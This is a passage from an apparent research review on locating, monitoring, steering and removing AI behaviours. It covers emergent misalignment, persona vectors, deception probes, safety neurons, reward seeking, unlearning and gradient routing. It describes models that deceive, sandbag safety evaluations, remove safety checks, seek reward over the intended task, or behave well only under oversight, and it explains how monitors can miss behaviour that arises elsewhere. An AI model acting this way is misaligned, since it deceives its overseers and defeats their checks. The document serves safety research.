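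Evidence specific to language-model agents is limited. The tool studies cover single decisions in open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. Even in multi-turn conversations, Gong and colleagues changed only the next decision. Wu and colleagues describe steering within a live agent loop as untested. None of these studies locates a skill that takes many steps, such as finding a bug, fixing it and checking the result.

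## Are safety-relevant behaviors localized

Deception, reward seeking and general misalignment are dispositions rather than skills. A model that can lie doesn't always lie, and researchers score a disposition by how often it appears when the model could have acted otherwise. The tests of readability, necessity, specificity and sufficiency still apply, with this rate in place of accuracy. A disposition may have a simpler location than a skill, because it may only determine whether the model uses abilities it already has. For example, one direction could control whether a model calls a tool.

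Some attempts to locate safety-relevant properties have failed. Mini and colleagues found no channels for the maze agent's unintended goal of reaching the corner, and Bair and colleagues found no small set of heads that stored hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal of harmful requests, by contrast, seems to depend on only a few directions. Researchers first identified one, and later work found more.

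### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answers unrelated to coding. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code also mattered.

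*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) examines what such training changes inside GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and steered the model with each one. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The top one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satire.

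Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. The first result is good evidence that the feature is sufficient to cause misalignment when the rest of the model is in place. The second is weaker evidence that the feature is necessary, because subtracting a fixed amount can push an activation past zero and oppose the behavior.

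Increases in the feature's activity were also detectable, in some cases before the misaligned behavior appeared. In the main comparison, these increases separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad, but the feature was already more active at 5 percent bad data. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment.

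Specificity is harder to establish because "misalignment" covers several behaviors. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did increase them. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice activated an understatement feature. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviors matched the mix produced by any single feature.

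These features probably come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for related text and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and brought the rates of misaligned models close to their original levels.

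### Removing a persona during training

A stricter test of necessity is to remove the relevant directions before the model becomes misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because only the description changed, it had to be the source of the difference in activations.

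Nadaf used these differences to find a four-dimensional persona subspace in each of four domains, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120).

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared persona subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0 percent, compared with 27.5 percent after removing a random subspace. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised its rate from 0 to as much as 45.4 percent, while adding a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment. However, the random subspace probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it disturbed the model less.

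Removing the subspace was less effective once the model was already misaligned, eliminating only 36 percent of the misalignment. Either the trained model had other ways to produce the behavior, or removal at this stage was a weaker intervention. Nadaf also blocked changes to certain weights along the subspace while leaving the activations alone, which barely affected misalignment (26.6 percent against 26.7 percent). Training could evidently produce misalignment without changing those weights in that direction.

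The intervention was not very specific, since the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for following that narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0. The same judge scored both outcomes for alignment, so the two results are not independent. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the broader disposition.

In a second experiment, Nadaf restricted how training could change another set of weight directions, which were associated with misalignment. This modestly reduced the model's measured preference for misaligned answers. But the model's score for portraying a bad character on request also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50, while the same restriction on random directions left that score almost unchanged. A tendency toward misaligned behavior may therefore share parts of the network with the useful skill of portraying bad characters.

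### Does a direction work in another model?

A direction found in one version of a model often affects the same behavior in another version, but not always. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned. Removing the direction reduced misalignment in several fine-tuned versions, including some trained on different data. Directions from different training sets mostly had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8.

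Nadaf compared three published versions of one model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training moved their activations in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the model.

The agreement can break down when the training data is less similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive mix of bad behaviors and active features.

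Moving a direction to a different model family requires learning a mapping between the two models' activation spaces, because their axes differ. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tried this across four families. The mapped directions reduced one symptom, code appearing where it didn't belong, by 13 to 46 percentage points. But random directions and directions perpendicular to the mapped ones worked about as well, so the reduction is not evidence that the models share a misalignment direction.

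Different fine-tuned models may also produce misalignment through some of the same attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contributed to each fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misalignment more than restoring those of matched random heads. This is evidence that the top heads help produce the misalignment, but the comparison does not show what else they do.

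Emergent misalignment may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment, and that their activations moved back and forth whether alignment was improving or worsening. It suggests that some apparent misalignment comes from superficial features of the training data, such as response length. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between kinds of code. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on code presented as educational.

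*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment transferred fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across kinds of task. When tutoring in any subject, models trained to be bad tutors were much more misaligned than models trained to give bad critiques. The differences would probably be smaller if all the models had simply adopted the same bad persona.

### Persona vectors and probes for deception

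*Persona Vectors* (Anthropic, 2025) starts with named traits, such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, and uses contrasting prompts to find a direction for each in a model's activations. Steering along a vector produced the corresponding trait. Trait changes caused by fine-tuning correlated strongly with how far the model's activations had moved along the vectors. The vectors therefore pass tests of readability and of the weaker form of sufficiency.

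These tests don't show that the vector is the only route to a trait, and steering a model away from the vector during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction while fine-tuning it. Misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, whereas steering with a random vector lowered it. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the constant push. The Anthropic researchers instead added the unwanted trait's vector during training, which limited the trait afterward. The two results are consistent, since there is less pressure for training to move a model toward a trait that the steering already supplies. However, Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once.

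The evidence on deception is mainly about whether it can be read from a model's activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One set of training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. The researchers then tested whether the probes could detect deception in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation.

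The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats, they detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did not consider this good enough for a robust defense. For example, a probe might respond to the subject of deception or to features of the scenarios rather than to an intention to mislead.

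Wang and colleagues provide some causal evidence that deception has several parts. They tested GPT-4o for three behaviors: confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have, removing safety checks to achieve a goal, and inventing facts about events after its training data ended. They used a version trained to cheat on coding tests to look for features that increased these behaviors in the original model.

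A feature active in conversations where one character lies to another caused the second-largest increase in false answers about missing tools. A feature associated with descriptions of crimes caused the largest increase in the removal of safety checks. Adding either feature increased all three behaviors, so neither was specific to one. The toxic persona feature increased the other two behaviors but not false answers about missing tools. A monitor based on that feature could therefore miss a form of deception that another feature would reveal.

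### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, approached the problem from the other side by looking for neurons that make a model safer. They compared three models, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b, before and after safety training. The training method only rescaled the neurons' activations, so each neuron kept its original input and output weights. The researchers ranked neurons by

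change score = √(average squared difference in activation between the two models)

If a neuron's activation differs by 3 on one token and by 4 on another, its score is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. The score measures how much training changed the neuron's activity, so a causal test is still needed.

Ordinary patching changes a single prediction, but whether an answer is safe depends on the whole text. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patch at every token. Each time, they ran the safer model on the text so far, copied the selected neurons' activations into the less safe model, and generated the next token with the patched model.

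Copying 20,000 neurons recovered more than 90 percent of the safety performance on the main benchmark. These were 5.7 percent of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. Copying an equal number of random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect. On a different benchmark, HarmBench, copying the 20,000 neurons moved Llama2's cost score, where lower is safer, from 5.0 to −8.0. Full safety training had moved it to −11.0, so copying the neurons reproduced 81 percent of the improvement.

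This is good evidence that these neurons are sufficient for safe behavior in an otherwise intact model, and the controls rule out a general effect of patching many neurons. But 20,000 neurons is a large set, and the most important neurons for safety overlapped considerably with those for helpfulness, though those for reasoning were distinct. When Chen and colleagues patched the shared neurons with activations from helpfulness training, the models became less safe, and patching in activations from safety training made them less helpful.

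Later methods try to remove this overlap. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) selects neurons that matter for harmful requests and drops those that also matter for harmless ones. This filter makes the remaining set more specific to harmful requests by design, but it might also leave out shared neurons that safety depends on.

Neurons alone are also unlikely to perform the whole safety computation. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron acts on only one token's residual stream and can't compare different tokens. It can transform or strengthen a safety signal already present, but another part of the network, such as an attention head, has to bring the relevant information into the stream.

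### Deliberately trained and natural misbehavior

Much of the evidence for simple misalignment directions comes from models that researchers made misaligned on purpose. Training on thousands of similar examples pushes the model the same way each time, so the change may be unusually easy to find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively straightforward. They already knew which behavior to look for, an automatic grader could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

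The researchers saw different patterns with data written by people. Some of these datasets, including harmless ones, made GPT-4o misaligned and incoherent. Once they excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. They concluded that the human-written data probably caused a different effect from emergent misalignment.

Another version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time before any further fine-tuning, mostly in a few narrow categories. Training on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate, but the misaligned answers stayed mostly within the same categories. Wang and colleagues did not trace this behavior to particular features. A persona direction that explains broad misalignment after training on bad advice might therefore not account for a narrower problem that arose in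 ordinary training.

### Reward seeking and varied training

A reward seeker is a model that pursues whatever produces its reward, such as the grader's approval, rather than the intended task. So far, the evidence for reward seeking is mostly behavioral. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader wanted.

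The result may not hold for every model or training method. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither result shows which part of a network would produce reward seeking.

A trait can become more common even if the reward never targets it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

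ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here T is the average level of a trait, s is the trait score of one response, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. The first term is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if training favors responses with the trait. The second term is nonzero only if a given response's score changes between training steps.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's hint, and those answers score 1 while the others score 0. If a training step multiplies the probability of the answers that follow the hint by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.8, the covariance between score and multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50 to 60 percent. This can happen even if the reward depends only on correctness, as long as following the hint often leads to a correct answer.

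Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints of varying accuracy. The equation's estimates closely matched the change in how often wrong hints swayed the model. The equation holds by definition, so the experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a limited number of responses.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A separate toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. It assumes that these strategies earn more reward on average than environment-specific skills and transfer at least as well.

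If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, the agent has 1,000 episodes in which to practice a trick that works in only one environment. With 1,000 environments, it has only 10. In both cases, it can practice a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000 episodes. This assumes that learning the strategy in one environment fully transfers to the others, which may not happen in real training.

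The prediction covers how widely a trait is shared across tasks, but not where it is located in the network. A model might use one reward-seeking direction in every environment or learn a separate mechanism in each, like the networks that learned addition twice. The two models could behave identically, but removing one direction would eliminate reward-seeking in every environment only in the first model.

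Even when a single direction represents a trait, that direction may rotate during training. The second term of the Price equation is then no longer zero, because the same response can receive a different score. Soubki and colleagues tracked SAE features and avoided this problem by training only the layers after the one they measured. In ordinary training, earlier layers change too, so researchers may have to find the direction again for each new version of the model.

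## Does locating a behavior make it possible to edit it

Suppose a developer has found the parts of a network that carry a dangerous behavior and plans to delete the behavior by changing them. The plan depends on six premises:

1. A small set of parts carries the behavior.
2. Existing methods can find that set.
3. Changing the set removes the behavior.
4. The removal holds in new situations.
5. Other skills survive.
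6. The removal outlasts further training.

Researchers have tested these premises mostly on facts, which are easier to insert, change and check than skills. They call the deletion of knowledge from a trained model *unlearning*.

Only some behaviors are confined to a small part of a network. A few attention heads account for much of a language model's math ability, but Michaud and colleagues found that even unrelated skills often shared neurons in small networks. A defender of deleting behaviors this way can reply that only the behavior to be deleted has to be compact, but the developer would still need to find it.

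### Causal tracing and the best place to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding a fact shows where to edit it. They located facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the first, a model completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

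effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

If restoring the activations raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5.

To edit facts, they mainly used a method called ROME. It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that returns information about a subject, and changes it by

W ← W + uvᵀ

where the vector v responds mainly to the subject and u supplies the new answer. ROME's developers had chosen which layers to edit partly because causal tracing showed large average effects there.

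If tracing finds the right place, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be the easiest to edit there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

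Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, using four editing methods in all, and tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

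Tracing a fact may not show where to edit it. Tracing identifies the activations that carry the fact during a normal run, whereas editing requires a place where a change can override it. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong edit in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others.

### Edits that work in random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows why it is risky to treat a successful edit as evidence of having found the right location, as researchers often do. Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with a simple difference of averages made the model more truthful, while steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

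Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to matching training that could edit any head. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, 5 worked as well as the full set, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

This seriously weakens edits as evidence of where a behavior is located, but it weakens deletion less. A trained edit can write a new signal into the residual stream from almost anywhere, whereas removing a head only takes away what that head contributes.

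### When the location is known in advance

Two groups stored knowledge in parts of a network they had chosen, to test whether unlearning fails because researchers look in the wrong place. Their results suggest different answers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two language models on questions about fictitious authors. They first trained all the weights on the answers to be kept. They then trained the models on the answers to be deleted, changing only 10 percent of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to delete these answers with four unlearning methods, changing either the same vectors or a random 10 percent elsewhere.

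Knowing the true location did not significantly improve the trade-off between forgetting some answers and keeping others. This may be because the target vectors also helped with the answers the models were meant to keep, since the first stage of training had used every weight. The random vectors could also compensate. When Lee and colleagues trained them to reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never learned the deleted answers, the random vectors did about as well as the target vectors.

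In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) put the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept in separate weights from the start. They inserted the personal details of six groups of invented people into models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each group's details could change only its own 5 percent of the eligible weights, scattered at random. The models were meant to forget three of the groups and remember the other three.

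The researchers measured how well each unlearning method found the right weights by the probability that it scored a random weight from the forgotten groups above a random weight from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted email addresses from the smaller model, the best of three current methods reached 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations reached 0.915. The simple method also made the model forget slightly more than the best of the other methods did, and it did less damage to the model's general abilities.

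This search is unusually hard because the weights are scattered, and a method that misses them might still find a skill concentrated in one head. But two of the methods choose whole components to edit, and they were no more precise within those components.

There is also evidence that editing the right location can work in models that nobody prepared in this way. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) introduced *ConceptVectors*, a benchmark of hundreds of vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge.

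### Where a fact is looked up and where it is read out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, offer the best answer to Hase and colleagues. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that this is because it finds the wrong stage of the computation. When a model says which sport an athlete plays, some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the athlete's representation. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only effects on the output tend to select these later components. Editing them can block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question may still reach it.

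To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained only those layers so that the model would give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They did this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the results with those of edits at other locations.

The researchers made the edits using sentences to complete, then tested whether they carried over to new situations by asking multiple-choice questions. Only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree, producing the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any other kind of edit. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

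The advantage was small when the researchers changed the answer for every athlete in one sport. The method also depends on a detailed understanding of how models look up facts. Researchers don't yet know whether a disposition such as reward seeking has a similar lookup stage to edit.

### Whether other skills survive

An unlearning method can appear to work because it has damaged the whole model. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), several methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology to between 23 and 25 percent, about what guessing would give. But its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell to between 20 and 29.5 percent.

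Similar knowledge is especially hard to separate. In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues found that some methods unlearned poorly when the details to forget were the same type as the details to keep. Their main experiments therefore paired different types, such as email addresses and birth cities, which makes the task easier than many real deletions.

More careful localization can limit the damage. The lookup edits changed fewer answers about similar facts than other edits did, and Sadhu and colleagues' own method kept MMLU accuracy within 3 points of the original. But a developer who tests only a few benchmarks can miss a loss. In the small attention model that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, removing a head improved one task and harmed another.

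### Whether the removal lasts

Removed knowledge often comes back. Guo and colleagues retrained models on half of the edited facts, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of those facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. This comparison covers only the task with 16 or 64 athletes. On a broader set of facts, the models recovered nothing no matter which parts the researchers had edited, so the test could not show which edits last longer.

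Boglioni and colleagues found a similar pattern. After further training on data about other people, the models edited by the two methods that choose components again revealed many of the deleted email addresses. Models edited by the method that was given the true locations revealed the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, the best current method did as well as that one. The methods also differ in how they unlearn, so location may not explain the whole difference.

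Deleted knowledge can return without any retraining. Companies often compress a model before releasing it by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. Sadhu and colleagues found that this rounding undid part of the unlearning, because the changes to individual weights were too small to survive it. They estimate the largest change that keeps the damage to other knowledge within a limit ε:

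largest change per weight ≈ √(2ε / nF)

n is the number of edited weights, and F measures how strongly changing them affects the knowledge to be kept. If all 8 billion weights are edited, with ε = 0.02 and F = 1, the largest change is about 0.000002. The smallest gap between rounding levels is about 0.0008, or 380 times as large.

Localizing a behavior allows larger changes because fewer weights are edited, but those changes can still be too small to survive rounding. The parts that Sadhu and colleagues selected contain 3.2 percent of the weights, which raises the limit on the size of the changes only to about 0.000012. They therefore enlarged every change in these parts that rounding would have erased. The model's accuracy on dangerous biology then fell by another 4 points after compression instead of recovering.

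They also checked whether the choice of parts mattered, using a measure of how much an edit changes the connections behind the original answers:

divergence = Σ|score before − score after| / Σ|score before|

If two connections have scores of 2 and 1 before the edit and 0.5 and 1 after it, the divergence is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5. Editing the selected parts produced a divergence of 1.143, compared with 0.743 for editing a random set of the same size, with equal forgetting. This supports choosing the parts causally. However, the scores come from the same method that selected the parts. Surviving compression also doesn't show that an edit would survive retraining.

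### Deciding the location during training

Instead of searching for a behavior afterward, developers can decide where the network will learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these gradients, depending on the example. For an activation a and a mask m, the network computes

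output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The output always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect what the network computes on that example. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 5 and masks of 1 and 0. They still output 3 and 5, but only the first neuron learns from the example.

Cloud and colleagues make a capability removable by adding neurons to some layers and training the network from scratch while routing selected examples to those neurons. They then delete the added neurons, and a little training on ordinary data repairs the damage from the deletion.

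Researchers tried to remove a small model's ability to handle stories that mention forests or trees, after training it on children's stories. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the ability than leaving the labeled stories out of training. The researchers attribute this to *absorption*. Once the extra neurons can handle forests, they also help with unlabeled forest stories, so the rest of the network makes fewer errors on them and has less to learn. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of routed data.

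In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words to target neurons. Deleting those neurons at first harmed performance on ordinary text more than on text about dangerous biology. After the repair and a brief retraining on biology, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on the biology text and only 0.032 above on ordinary text.

### Routing in a reinforcement-learning agent

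Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent on a 5-by-5 grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. An episode ended when the agent reached either one. The training program could detect which one the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when there was oversight.

The policy had one expert network for diamonds, one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode ended on a square under oversight, only the matching expert learned from it, and the gate learned to choose that expert. All other episodes trained the network as usual. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert.

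With 5 percent oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the comparison methods with six times as much oversight. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ghosts without it. Training only on episodes with oversight failed altogether.

This is direct evidence that routing can separate two goals in an agent, although the task was very simple and each goal had its own expert from the start. The method works only if the network still behaves coherently after the unwanted part is removed, which is harder to ensure when two goals depend on the same skills.

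### Masking biology in a language model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations, which restricts learning more strictly and disrupts it less. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology. In each transformer block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for this purpose:

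| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved parts only |
| Labeled as another subject | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the reserved parts are set to zero. The training described in the second row prepares the model for this by teaching the rest of the network to work without them.

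At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. In general, it performed as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less computing power. It also kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that models lacked when the researchers filtered out those subjects as well.

Shilov and colleagues tested how durable the removal was by retraining several models on biology until they matched a model that had learned it normally. The masked model took 350 steps, as did a model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method applied after training, took 50 steps. The masked model's weaker general performance may explain part of its resistance to relearning. In the later stages of retraining, it learned at about the same rate as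 a model that had trained without the biology articles and stopped training early, when its general knowledge matched the masked model's.

A related experiment reserved part of a network for one kind of knowledge and measured how much leaked into the rest. Researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and reserved part of it for Spanish, but left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled. From those 144 million unlabeled tokens, the rest of the network learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. Larger models leaked less, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

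Newer work extends this approach. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a core module learns general knowledge and small additional modules learn particular capabilities, so a developer can offer versions of one model with different modules removed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes unwanted behavior to added weights that can be removed. Its models have up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning.

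### Someone has to label the behavior

All these methods need a person or a program to label at least some examples of the behavior during training, though absorption reduces how many labels are needed. Penalties on long connections can produce modules without labeled examples, but then each module's function depends on the course of training.

Labels can also fail to separate two behaviors. The maze agent's two goals, the cheese and the corner, nearly always coincided during training. To route them to different parts of the network, its trainers would have needed to add mazes where the goals led to different places. They would have known to do this only if they already suspected the second goal.

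### Monitoring, steering and permanent removal

Monitoring needs the least localization. A developer only has to find one place where the behavior is readable, even if other skills use the same neurons or the behavior has copies elsewhere. After gradient routing, the developer could watch for strong activity in the part of the network reserved for the behavior. But a monitor can fail if the behavior starts to come from somewhere else. Wang and Veitch changed how truthful a model was by editing random heads that their probes had not selected, so a monitor that watched only the selected heads could have missed the cause.

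To steer a behavior, a developer needs a place in the network where an intervention changes it. This doesn't have to be the only such place or the one the network normally uses, so directions found in one misaligned model can be useful even if the model has other routes to misalignment. The intervention has to stay in place while the model runs, so steering works best when the developer controls the model and users can't turn the steering off.

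To remove a behavior permanently, the developer has to find every part of the network that can produce it, and these parts must do little else that matters. Even then, someone can train the model to do it again. The Wikipedia model trained without biology and related subjects still learned biology in 350 steps, so deleting a capability from a model with public weights can make it harder to restore but can't prevent someone from restoring it.
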